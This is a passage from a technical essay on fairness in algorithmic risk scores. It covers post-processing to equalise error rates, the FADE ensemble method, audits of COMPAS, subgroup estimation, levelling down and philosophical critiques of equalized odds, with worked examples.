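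However, the shares may not stay fixed. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), most studies treat a judge's tendency to follow a score as permanent. The falling use of scores in Virginia suggests that it can change, and judges who noticed that the labels had been adjusted to offset their habits might well change those habits.

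## When retraining or combining models does better

So far the agency has had only a binary label and the person's group to work with. If it can also see the score behind the label, or train its own models, it can often equalise error rates with fewer new mistakes.

### What a binary label leaves out

Mishler and colleagues split the COMPAS scale in two, so defendants with scores of 5 and 10 were both labelled "high risk". Their correction then gave black defendants with either score the same chance of losing that label, whatever their age or criminal record.

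The invented example with 1,200 people shows what a ranking can be worth. With only the label, exact equality raised the number of mistakes from 384 to 440. Suppose the score also divides group 0's 330 high-risk people into two bands:

| Band | People with $Y^0=1$ | People with $Y^0=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 120 | 30 |
| Borderline | 90 | 90 |

The agency keeps every label in the very high band and a random third of those in the borderline band. Group 0 then has 60 false positives among its 300 safe people and 150 false negatives among the other 300, so its cFPR is 0.2 and its cFNR is 0.5. Group 1 already has those rates, so its labels don't change. The total number of mistakes stays at 384, because half of the borderline labels were wrong.

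This example is the most favourable possible. If 55 per cent of the borderline people had $Y^0=1$ and the combined totals for the two bands stayed the same, exact equality would lead to about 401 mistakes, which is still fewer than 440.

Hardt and colleagues work out the general case. As a cut-off moves along a continuous score, the group's error rates trace a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on the graph used earlier. The agency can also reach points below the curve by choosing at random between two cut-offs. Only people who score between the two cut-offs then get a random label, since those above both are always labelled high-risk and those below both never are. The region under the curve includes every useful point that the single label allowed, so the best equal error rates cannot be worse than before.

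Fairness rules can still be expensive. Hardt and colleagues tested several on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that a lender profits from applicants who have more than an 82 per cent chance of repaying.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
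| Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs so much because the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score works worst.

### Where post-processing fails, and where it does not

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly correcting a label can go. In its example, half of all people have the bad outcome. Group membership $A$ matches the outcome with probability $1-\epsilon$, and one other feature, $X$, matches it with probability $1-2\epsilon$. Among people with the same outcome, $X$ is unrelated to $A$.

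When $\epsilon=0.05$, the most accurate label copies $A$ and is wrong about 5 per cent of people. It flags everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, so its error rates differ between the groups as much as possible. Since everyone in a group has the same label, a derived predictor can only have one probability of a high-risk label for each group. Equal error rates require the same probability in both, and half of all labels are then wrong, whatever that probability is. A label that copied $X$ would have equal error rates in the two groups and be wrong about only 10 per cent of people.

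A continuous score would have saved the correction. The chance of the bad outcome for each combination of group and feature is:

| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.6% | 32% |
| Group 1 | 68% | 99.4% |

With a cut-off of 20 per cent in group 0 and 80 per cent in group 1, the agency flags exactly the people with $X=1$. The binary label had grouped people at 32 per cent with people at 0.6 per cent as "low risk", so no later adjustment could separate them.

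However, a continuous score helps only if its developer included the right inputs. Woodworth and colleagues also consider a developer who wants a simple linear score with few inputs. If the score can use only one, the developer picks $A$ and leaves out $X$, so post-processing again reduces the score to a constant. The constant's squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the best fair score of the same kind. They conclude that training itself has to account for fairness. Their procedure trains a model under an approximate fairness constraint and then post-processes it with fresh data.

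Post-processing has done much better on real data. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing, because the rival methods often started from a more accurate model or had to meet a looser limit on disparity. To see how good each model's underlying score was, they took the models trained to be fair and reset their group cut-offs to maximise accuracy. They call this "unprocessing". They then picked the most accurate model for each dataset and post-processed it to a range of disparity limits. It matched or beat the accuracy of all the other models at every level of disparity.

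A theorem by Hardt and colleagues helps explain this result. If the score is the best possible estimate of each person's risk, group cut-offs on it can satisfy equalized odds with as low a loss as any rule that uses all the covariates. A slightly worse score adds only a little loss. The extra loss is at most $2\sqrt2\,d$, where $d$ is the largest difference between the actual score and the best one in the share of people above any cut-off, among people with the same group and outcome. When $d$ is 0.01, this limit is about 0.03.

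Cruz and Hardt used observed outcomes and ordinary tables of survey data, for which modern methods probably come close to the best possible score. An agency that cares about $Y^0$ has less reason for confidence, because the theorem guarantees little for a score trained on $Y$ when interventions are effective.

### The best rule when the covariates are available

For $Y^0$, the best possible score is $\mu_0$, the expected untreated outcome given a person's group, covariates and input score. To see why cut-offs on it are enough, consider one person with risk $\mu_0$. A high-risk label changes the expected loss by $w^+(1-\mu_0)-w^-\mu_0$. It also raises the group's false-positive rate in proportion to $1-\mu_0$ and lowers its false-negative rate in proportion to $\mu_0$. If each limit has a fixed price, as in the earlier discussion of Lagrange multipliers, the total effect is linear in $\mu_0$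 and changes sign at most once. The best rule is therefore a cut-off for each group, with coin tosses only for ties. (Under exact equality, everyone in the better-predicted group can be tied, which is how randomisation comes back.)

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives the formula for one fairness limit and equal error costs. The rule flags a person if

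$$\eta(x,a)\ \ge\ \tfrac12+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,w(x,a),$$

where $\eta$ is the person's risk, $w$ is how much flagging that person would widen the gap, and $\lambda$ is the price of the limit. If $\lambda w$ is 0.1, the cut-off rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If flagging the person would narrow the gap, $w$ is negative and the cut-off falls.

Other recent methods require the agency to know less or cover more fairness criteria. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) adjusts each person's cut-off using the estimated probability that they belong to each group, so it can work when nobody records the group at the time of the decision. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) takes a similar approach to classifiers built on closed language models, which users cannot retrain. It estimates the joint probability of group and outcome for each case, then uses a linear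 program to find the best fair rule from these estimates. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) shows that one linear program can cover equalized odds, equal accuracy and equal rates of positive labels.

An agency that estimated its change rates with a plug-in or doubly robust estimator has already fitted a model of $\mu_0$. It could apply cut-offs to that model's predictions instead of randomly changing the old labels. If the model is good, this should produce fewer mistakes, because $\mu_0$ combines the old score with the covariates. But the clerk would need every person's covariates, and the agency would in effect be introducing a new instrument, which many agencies cannot do.

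### FADE: combining old and new models

Mishler and Kennedy developed FADE (FAir Double Ensemble learning) for agencies that can train models but do not want to discard the score they have. The user chooses a list of ingredients, $b_1,\dots,b_k$, which can include the existing score, newly trained models and a constant. The new predictor is a weighted sum of them:

$$f=\beta_1b_1+\dots+\beta_kb_k.$$

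Accuracy is the mean squared error, $E[(f-Y^0)^2]$. The unfairness measures are gaps between the groups' average predictions, taken among people with $Y^0=0$, among people with $Y^0=1$, or among everyone. Each gap is linear in the weights, so it can be written as $m_j^T\beta$ for some vector $m_j$. FADE then minimises the squared error plus a penalty for each squared gap:

$$E[(b^T\beta-Y^0)^2]+\sum_j\lambda_j\,(m_j^T\beta)^2.$$

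Because everything here is quadratic, the best weights have an explicit formula:

$$\beta_\lambda=\Big(E[bb^T]+\sum_j\lambda_j\,m_jm_j^T\Big)^{-1}E[Y^0b].$$

Since $Y^0$ is often missing, the doubly robust quantity $\phi$ takes its place in the estimates.

The formula is what makes a large search cheap. A computer inverts the matrix $E[bb^T]$ once. Each penalty then changes the inverse by a simple correction, known as the Sherman–Morrison formula, so trying a new set of penalties takes only a little multiplication. With a single penalty, the gap shrinks from its unpenalised value $u$ to

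$$\frac{u}{1+\lambda k},\qquad k=m^TE[bb^T]^{-1}m.$$

A penalty with $\lambda k=9$, for example, leaves a tenth of the original gap. Mishler and Kennedy tried 11 values for each of three penalties, which makes 1,331 predictors. On simulated data, training and evaluating them all took less than ten seconds on a 2013 laptop. The user can then pick a predictor from the whole set without fixing the limits in advance.

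Models already trained to be fair can also be included in the combination. On American census data, with observed outcomes, Mishler and Kennedy combined five ordinary models with three fair models trained by other methods. The penalties cut the gaps between men and women from 0.14 to 0.00 among people with low incomes and from 0.25 to 0.01 among people with high incomes. The squared error rose from 0.14 to 0.15, compared with 0.18 for a constant prediction.

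### What FADE found for COMPAS

Mishler and Kennedy applied FADE to ProPublica's Broward County data to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years if released. They divided the defendants into five sets of about 1,040 people, for training the component models, fitting the outcome and decision models, and testing. The new models used only three facts about each defendant: whether they were under 25, whether they were over 45, and how many prior arrests they had. Mishler and Kennedy converted COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 into predictions from 0.1 to 1.

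| Predictor | Squared error | Gap among people with $Y^0=0$ | Gap among people with $Y^0=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Best combination, no penalty | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Nearly all of the 1,331 penalised combinations were both fairer and more accurate than COMPAS. Some reduced a gap to zero with hardly any increase in squared error over the unpenalised combination.

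Most of the improvement did not need the penalties. Plain logistic regression on three facts already had a lower error than COMPAS and much smaller gaps. None of the predictors was very accurate, either. COMPAS improved on a constant by 0.02 and the best models by 0.04. (Predicting one half for everyone gives an error of exactly 0.25, so the constant's 0.26 also shows how rough these figures are.)

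FADE's results do not show that it beats random changes to the COMPAS label, which raised the share of mistakes from 36 to 39 per cent at a limit of 0.05, because the two sets of results use different measures. FADE's gaps are differences in average predictions, which can be small when the predictions vary little. Suppose that 60 per cent of safe people in one group have a predicted risk of 0.55, compared with 30 per cent in the other, and that everyone else has 0.45. The average predictions are 0.51 and 0.48, a gap of 0.03. With a cut-off at 0.5, however, the false-positive rates are 60 and 30 per cent, a gap of 0.30.

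Mishler and Kennedy mention two ways to turn a prediction into a label, one of which is to treat the prediction as a probability and toss a coin with that weight. This preserves the gaps, but the share of mistakes becomes the squared error plus the average of $f(1-f)$. For well-calibrated predictions the two terms are equal, so a squared error of 0.22 would mean about 44 mistakes per 100 people, which is more than randomly changed COMPAS labels produce.

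The other way is to use a cut-off, which usually makes fewer mistakes but can reopen the gaps or produce a useless label. In the census data, one combination with a cut-off of 0.5 had no gaps and an error rate of 0.24. The constant's squared error implies that about 24 per cent of people in those data had high incomes, so labelling nobody a high earner would give the same figures.

The COMPAS results show that a county could replace the score with a simple risk estimate that is at least as accurate and has smaller average gaps. To find out whether labels based on that estimate would do better than randomly changed labels, someone would have to choose group cut-offs for the estimate and compare both sets of labels on the same defendants.

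Kim (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, puts similar limits on predictions for a different counterfactual. Courts are unlikely to stop detaining people altogether, so an agency may want to know the risk if detention became rarer. Kim multiplies each person's odds of the intervention by a factor $\delta$, which changes the probability from $\pi$ to

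$$\frac{\delta\pi}{\delta\pi+1-\pi}.$$

With $\delta=0.5$, a court that now detains 40 of 100 similar defendants would detain 25. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the target becomes $Y^0$ again. Kim's fairness examples limit the gap in average predictions, either overall or among people who share a legitimate characteristic. This constraint is a form of independence rather than equalized odds. The paper's application concerns text-message reminders.

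### The fairest of the equally accurate models

Many different models can predict an outcome about equally well, and some of them are fairer than others. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, search for the fairest one. Instead of limiting the gap and minimising the loss, they limit the loss and minimise the gap:

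$$\min_f\ |\text{disparity}(f)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}(f)\le(1+\delta)\,\text{loss}(\text{existing model}).$$

Here $\delta$ is the extra loss that the agency will accept. Many agencies would find this easier to set than a limit on the gap. A bank knows what default rate it can afford, but it may not know what difference in credit scores is tolerable. The search also needs only the existing model's average loss, while post-processing needs that model's prediction for each person. The search can return a random mixture of two models.

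In an audit of COMPAS, Coston and colleagues searched among logistic regressions on age and number of prior offences whose training loss was within 1 per cent of COMPAS's. The table gives the average prediction for black defendants minus the average for white defendants:

| Defendants compared | Smallest difference found | Largest difference found | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
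| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

Even the most unequal of these models had smaller differences than COMPAS, which is possible because COMPAS uses other inputs and may not belong to the set. American law can excuse a practice that harms one group more than another if it is a "business necessity". Coston and colleagues argue that finding an equally accurate and fairer model weakens this defence, because it is then hard to call the existing model necessary.

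But no model in the set removed the differences among people with the same outcome. Mishler and Kennedy were more optimistic about the same county's data, partly because they allowed more kinds of model and set no strict limit on the loss. One per cent of a squared error of 0.22 is about 0.002, too small to show at two decimal places.

The audit treats observed reoffending as if it were $Y^0$. Coston and colleagues assume that time in jail did not affect reoffending, and they had no data on defendants who stayed in jail. In a second application, they accounted for missing outcomes. They used 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, which had funded 45 per cent of them. They simulated decisions and defaults from models fitted to the real ones, so that they would know the outcome for every applicant. A search that used predicted outcomes for the unfunded applicants reduced the difference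 in average predicted risk between applicants from poorer areas and others, with little change in accuracy. Evaluating the models on funded applicants alone understated the disparities.

### More than two groups

The linear program extends easily to more groups. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) notes that a derived predictor needs two probabilities for each group. With $K$ groups, limiting both gaps for every pair takes $2K(K-1)$ inequalities. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 groups, which require 60 probabilities and 1,740 inequalities. A solver can still handle a program of this size quickly.

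The accuracy lost is a bigger problem. Every group has to reach the same error rates, so a small group for which the score works badly can make the corrected score useless for everyone. If we add a third, much smaller group to the invented example, in which 40 per cent of people have $Y^0=1$, with a cFPR of 0.4 and a cFNR of 0.5, the score is only slightly better than guessing in that group. With equal costs, the best labels under exact equality then mark everyone as low risk, and the number of mistakes among the original 1,200 people rises from 440 to 480.

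Checking each characteristic separately avoids this but can miss large disparities. Suppose that four groups have equal numbers of safe people and these false-positive rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The rate is 0.3 for black people, white people, men and women, but black men have twice as many false alarms as black women.

Wastvedt and colleagues propose three summaries for such cases, each based on the absolute gaps between all pairs of groups. The average, here 0.13, measures the overall level of unfairness. The maximum, here 0.2, is the gap between the worst pair, which an average over many groups can hide. The variance, here 0.01, measures how much the gaps differ. The linear program limits the maximum, and with a few extra variables it could limit the average too.

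Chance alone produces some gaps, especially between small groups. To allow for this, Wastvedt and colleagues shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate each summary. Their "u-value" is the share of shuffles in which the real figure exceeds the shuffled one by more than a tolerance chosen by the user. The test assumes that the score is too unfair, unlike an ordinary significance test, and only a low u-value is evidence against that assumption. A hospital therefore cannot call its score fair merely because it has too few patients to show that it is unfair.

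They used a tolerance of 0.1 for the COVID-19 risk score described earlier, which a health system had trained on 1,469 patients. The groups combined two age bands with three racial categories. The average and the maximum both had high u-values, so the test did not show that the score was fair enough. The variance passed, but even a very unfair score could pass, because gaps lie between 0 and 1 and a variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32.

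### Groups too small to measure

In that analysis, Wastvedt and colleagues had to put all patients who were neither white nor black into one category. Asian and American Indian patients may have very different error rates, which a combined figure would hide.

The amount of data needed grows quickly as groups shrink. Woodworth and colleagues give a sample size that guarantees a test can tell a score with no gap from one with a gap of at least $\alpha$. It is inversely proportional to $\alpha^2$ and to the population share of the smallest combination of group and outcome. For a gap of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 100,000 people if the smallest combination makes up 10 per cent of the population, and a million if it makes up 1 per cent. These are worst-case guarantees for observed outcomes, and far fewer people may be enough in practice.

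Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, reduce the problem by borrowing information from the other groups. They rewrite a group's false-negative rate as

$$\text{cFNR}(S,a)=\text{cFNR}(S)\cdot\frac{P(A=a\mid Y^0=1,\,S=0)}{P(A=a\mid Y^0=1)}.$$

The first factor is the overall false-negative rate, which is easier to estimate. The fraction is the group's share of the missed cases divided by its share of all patients at risk. If a group makes up 5 per cent of patients at risk but 10 per cent of those the score missed, its false-negative rate is twice the overall rate.

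The method can estimate the shares from more of the data by assuming $Y^0\perp A\mid X$, meaning that patients with the same covariates have the same risk regardless of group. It also uses records of patients who have no risk score or outcome to estimate how group membership relates to the covariates. It gives these outside records more weight the better they predict group membership in the main data.

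The estimates remained usable in simulations that broke the extra assumption, but the assumption is still awkward for a study of fairness. If one group is at greater risk for reasons the hospital does not record, such as poorer past care, the method will treat its members as no riskier than similar patients in other groups, and may miss part of the disparity it was meant to find.

They applied this method to 3,649 COVID-19 patients in five racial and ethnic groups. The estimate for black patients became much more precise, even though the data contained only 11 observed false negatives among them. The outside records, from 8,449 patients, had almost no influence, with a weight of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up 1.5 per cent of the total, or about 55 people. The older estimator had put their false-negative rate at 100 per cent, with no confidence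 interval. The new one gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0 to 100 per cent.

A linear program would use that estimate like any other and return two precise-looking probabilities for the group. With so few patients, those probabilities could widen the gap as easily as narrow it, and under strict limits they would also affect everyone else's labels.

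## Who is made worse off by equal error rates

An agency usually equalises error rates to help people for whom the score works badly, but the correction can make the labels less accurate for every group. In the invented example, exact equality raises mistakes from 210 to 225 among the 600 people in group 0, and from 174 to 215 among the 600 in group 1. With equal cost weights, the loss rises from 0.35 to 0.375 in group 0 and from 0.29 to 0.358 in group 1.

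In this example, neither group could have gained, because a group's loss depends only on its own two probabilities, and each label was already the better guess for the people who had it.

The corrected COMPAS score has the same pattern. With a limit of 0.05, mistakes rise from about 36 to 37 per 100 black defendants and from about 35 to 42 per 100 white defendants, as calculated from Chouldechova's base rates and the published error rates.

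A group's loss differs from its welfare, however. At a bail hearing, a defendant prefers a low-risk label whether or not it is correct, so the 55 people in group 0 whose label changes from high-risk to low-risk are better off. The harm from the 35 of them who will be arrested falls on their victims. On a child-welfare hotline, both kinds of error often hurt the same community, so the loss better reflects the group's welfare.

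### Levelling down

Equal error rates do not require good error rates. An agency can satisfy the constraint by labelling everyone at random with the same probability.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for making a better-served group worse off without helping the other group. They imagine a model that misses more future lung cancers in black patients than in white ones. A hospital can relabel some borderline black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but sends more healthy people for scans. Once further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much, the hospital can close the remaining gap only by relabelling some white patients as low risk. Those patients then miss their scans, with no benefit to black patients.

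In the invented example, the linear program levels down if the agency equalises only the false-negative rates. To minimise total mistakes, it removes two-sevenths of group 0's high-risk labels. Missed cases rise from 90 to 150 in group 0 and stay at 90 in group 1. The agency could instead level up by giving high-risk labels to 40 per cent of group 1's low-risk people. Missed cases in group 1 would fall to 54, but false alarms would rise from 84 to about 218. Levelling up adds 98 mistakes in total, compared with 26 for levelling down, so a program that weights all mistakes equally levels down.

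The agency chooses the weights, though. In this example, levelling up gives the lower total weighted error if a missed case is weighted more than about 1.8 times as heavily as a false alarm. A hospital that weights both errors equally in cancer screening is partly responsible for the problem.

When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the methods raised the chosen rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off one. The researchers also cite a review of computer-vision methods, most of which narrowed the gap in recall while lowering average recall for every group. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reports one simulation in which a constraint meant to equalise the share of positive labels that were wrong raised that share in both groups. A developer who reports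 only the gap between groups will not notice these changes.

Philosophers have long debated the same problem. A strict egalitarian, who values only equality and values it for its own sake, would have to approve of a city that ended inequality in public housing by abolishing public housing. According to the levelling-down objection, a change that benefits nobody can't be an improvement in any respect.

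Egalitarians have several replies. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value welfare as well as equality and can say that abolishing public housing is better in one way but much worse overall. Others value equality for its effects. If unequal treatment causes stigma or resentment, making treatment more equal may help people even when the labels become less accurate. Prioritarians drop equality as a goal and give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, so they have no reason to level down.

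Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justifiable in practice, because developers do not measure the benefits that would have to outweigh the harm. This is a fair criticism of imposing exact equality by default. It applies less to an agency that chooses its limits after seeing how many extra mistakes they cause, as a pluralist would. In the invented example, closing the last percentage point of the gap in error rates adds about four mistakes among 1,200 people, and the agency can consider whether the added equality justifies them.

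Their alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group. In the linear program, an agency would replace the limits on the gaps with caps on the rates themselves:

$$\text{cFPR}(S_\theta,a)\le m^+,\qquad \text{cFNR}(S_\theta,a)\le m^-\qquad\text{for each group } a.$$

These constraints are also linear in $\theta$. Suppose the agency caps only the false-negative rate, at 5/12, the level that exact equality produced. Group 0 already meets the cap and keeps its labels, and group 1 gets the same labels as under exact equality. The total is 425 mistakes instead of 440, though group 0's false-positive rate stays at 0.40. Unlike limits on the gaps, which can always be met, caps can be impossible to meet. For example, no random changes to this score can bring both of group 0's error rates down to 0.3.

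### What the Pareto theorem proves

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that fair decisions are nearly always worse than some available alternative, by the standards of a certain class of people. The result is easy to overstate unless "fair", "worse" and that class of people are carefully defined.

A policy gives each person with recorded features $x$ a probability $d(x)$ of a positive decision, such as a college place. A budget limits the share of people who can receive a positive decision. Counterfactual equalized odds here means that the decision $D$ is independent of group $A$ given $Y^1$, or $D\perp A\mid Y^1$, where $Y^1$ is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. The proof also works with $Y^0$ in place of $Y^1$.

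Each stakeholder assigns a value $u(x)$ to admitting an applicant with features $x$ and judges a policy $d$ by its expected value, $E[d(X)\,u(X)]$. A policy is Pareto dominated if some alternative within the budget is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. It is strongly Pareto dominated if some alternative within the budget is better for every stakeholder.

The theorem has two main conditions:

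- The stakeholders agree on whether admitting any given applicant is worthwhile, and they rank the applicants within each group in the same order. They may disagree about how much weight to give one group over another.
- The values $u(X)$ have a density, which rules out large numbers of applicants with exactly the same value.

If every group also contains applicants worth admitting, then for almost every joint distribution of $X$ and $Y^1$, every policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. Any exceptions are negligible in the way that a single point is on a line.

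An undominated policy must use a cut-off for each group, admitting everyone above it and nobody below. With two groups, the budget and the requirement of equal admission rates among people who would graduate together determine both cut-offs. These cut-offs would also equalise admission rates among people who would not graduate only by coincidence.

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated applicants to a college that can admit half of them. About a third belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities. The stakeholders all value graduates, and they value diversity to different degrees:

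$$u(x)=P(Y^1=1\mid X=x)+\lambda\,\mathbb 1\{\text{disadvantaged group}\},\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For $\lambda=1/4$, the best policy under counterfactual equalized odds admitted fewer disadvantaged applicants and produced fewer graduates than another policy would have. Kusner's counterfactual fairness did worse still, because it required the college to hold a lottery that gave every applicant a one-half chance of admission.

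This result is serious for an agency that has detailed risk estimates and makes the decisions itself, but less relevant to a court that has only a binary label. If the court knows just the label and the group, it can distinguish only four kinds of people, so the values have no density and the theorem does not apply. The better policies may exist, but the court lacks the information to use them.

The agreement among stakeholders is also less plausible for detention than for college places. Two people who disagree about how much risk justifies jail disagree about whether detaining some defendants is worthwhile at all. The theorem also excludes anyone who cares directly about the gap in error rates, because it assumes that each stakeholder adds up values person by person. It shows that equalising error rates sacrifices other goals, but not whether the sacrifice is justified.

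Allowing some difference in error rates weakens the result further. The argument depends on two exact equations and one free cut-off, whereas approximate limits can leave a range of cut-offs that satisfy both. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) extends this line of work and maintains that the spirit of its critique also covers approximate constraints. That is reasonable for tight limits, but a limit loose enough to include an undominated policy does not force anyone to choose a dominated one.

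*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) responds to the same admissions example with a measure that instead compares outcomes with those in a baseline world. Many undominated policies satisfy this measure perfectly.

### Error rates and the distribution of risk

Another objection is that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfair treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a fair rule applies the same standard to everyone, for example by detaining all defendants whose risk is above a fixed cut-off. Such a rule usually produces different error rates if the groups have different distributions of risk.

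Suppose that every defendant has either a 10 or a 60 per cent risk, that the court knows which, and that it detains everyone at 60 per cent. There are 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
| People at 10% risk | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 31% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | 14% | 40% |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, and its risk estimates are correct. The gaps in error rates arise because group 0 has more people at 60 per cent risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because a fair standard concerns the people at the cut-off, while an error rate averages over everyone on either side of it.

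A group's error rate can also improve without anyone in the group being better off. If police arrested another 1,350 people from group 0 who would never reoffend, and the court released them all, the group's false-positive rate would fall to 10 per cent.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar problem in the Broward County data. Their model of violent reoffending was about as good at ranking black defendants as white ones, with scores of 0.76 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They could equalise the false-positive rates by making the predictions for black defendants worse, but this meant reducing the score for black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57.

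They also show that equalising error rates can harm both groups. Suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a cut-off of 25 per cent. The best way to equalise false-positive rates is then a cut-off of 17 per cent for white defendants and 31 per cent for black defendants. (The 2018 text prints these figures the other way round, but then describes the white cut-off as too strict and the black one as too lenient.) The court would detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25 per cent and release some black defendants whose risk is above it. Since most violent crime happens between people who know each other, many of the victims of those released will be black.

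This argument is convincing that a gap in error rates doesn't by itself reveal its cause, since a higher false-positive rate may come from a harsher standard, worse information or a different distribution of risk. The case for a single cut-off is weaker, because it requires accurate risk estimates. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests overstates their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this and suggest predicting violent crime, where arrest records are probably less biased. Equalized odds has the same weakness, since biased arrests also distort the record of who had $Y^0=1$.

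Using a single cut-off also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. If detaining black defendants does more social harm, different cut-offs might be right, but an agency should then base them on that harm. We have no reason to expect the resulting error rates to be equal.

### The case for equal error rates

The best argument for equal error rates starts with the people harmed by mistakes. A defendant who is jailed but would have stayed out of trouble loses their freedom for everyone else's safety. In ProPublica's figures, black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have a score above "low". The score treated equal risks equally, but that is little comfort to them. Their scores were high because other people with similar records reoffended, and those records may partly reflect discrimination.

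Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending rates are a product of past social and economic discrimination, but argue that this doesn't make the risk estimates inaccurate. An accurate estimate can still place an unfair burden on innocent people. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), drawing on Chouldechova, argues that unequal error rates harm one group where higher predicted risk leads to stricter penalties.

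The argument also applies to neglect. A child the hotline misses had no part in creating the group's distribution of risk, and a higher false-negative rate leaves more such children in danger.

Hardt and colleagues add that equal error rates give developers a reason to collect better information about the group the score serves badly. The Broward County figures weaken this argument for COMPAS, because worse information about black defendants does not appear to have caused the gap. The argument may be stronger elsewhere. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) finds that fairness constraints on lending help in more situations when a bank systematically underestimates a group's credit scores, because the bank would otherwise lend that group too little and the constraint pushes it to lend more.

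These arguments support protecting particular people from particular mistakes, which making both error rates exactly equal may not do. In the invented example, equalising both rates raises the number of safe people labelled high-risk from 204 to 240. Equalising only the false-positive rates reduces that number to 144, but leads to 105 more missed cases.

The COMPAS correction did little for the people ProPublica was worried about. With Chouldechova's base rates, it removed the high-risk label from roughly 60 black defendants who would not reoffend and gave it to more than 200 white defendants who also would not.

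Approximate limits change who gains and who loses, as well as by how much:

| Limit on both gaps | Loss, group 0 | Loss, group 1 | cFPR, group 0 | cFPR, group 1 | cFNR, group 0 | cFNR, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.388 | 0.290 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.402 | 0.296 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.358 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

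Safe people in both groups are less likely to get a high-risk label under a limit of 0.05 than under exact equality. A court that mainly wants to avoid wrongful detention should therefore prefer the looser limit. A hotline should be wary of that limit, because it would miss over half of the children in danger in group 0, up from 30 per cent. If missed children matter most, the hotline needs to give those errors more weight or cap the false-negative rate.

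### Labels that depend on chance

The corrected score assigns some labels by random draw, so two people with the same group, record and original label can end up with different labels. They had the same chance before the draw, but afterwards one may be in jail and the other at home.

Small and colleagues object to randomisation on grounds of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should have similar chances. In their credit example, randomisation violated this principle at the cut-off. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance of a loan, while one with a score of 25 had a 50 per cent chance, although the first was only 1.03 times as likely to default.

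An ordinary cut-off has the same defect in a more extreme form. COMPAS defendants with scores of 4 and 5 may be nearly identical, yet one is always classed as low risk and the other as high risk. Chance already affects court cases, for instance when a court assigns judges at random. Lotteries can also be a fair way to share something scarce, such as tutoring places, among people with equal claims.

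These replies work better for tutoring than for detention. Defendants are not competing for a fixed number of releases, and those who share a label do not have equal claims to it. In the invented example, 79 per cent of group 1's low-risk labels are correct. When the clerk's draw changes one of them to high-risk, the defendant loses the benefit of evidence in their favour and has no fact about themselves to dispute on appeal.

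The agency can make one draw per case and record it, so that nobody can repeat the draw until they like the result. It can't replace the draw by showing the judge the probability. In the example, the four probabilities are all different (0, 5/6, 1/6 and 1), so a judge who saw one could work out the original label and ignore the correction.

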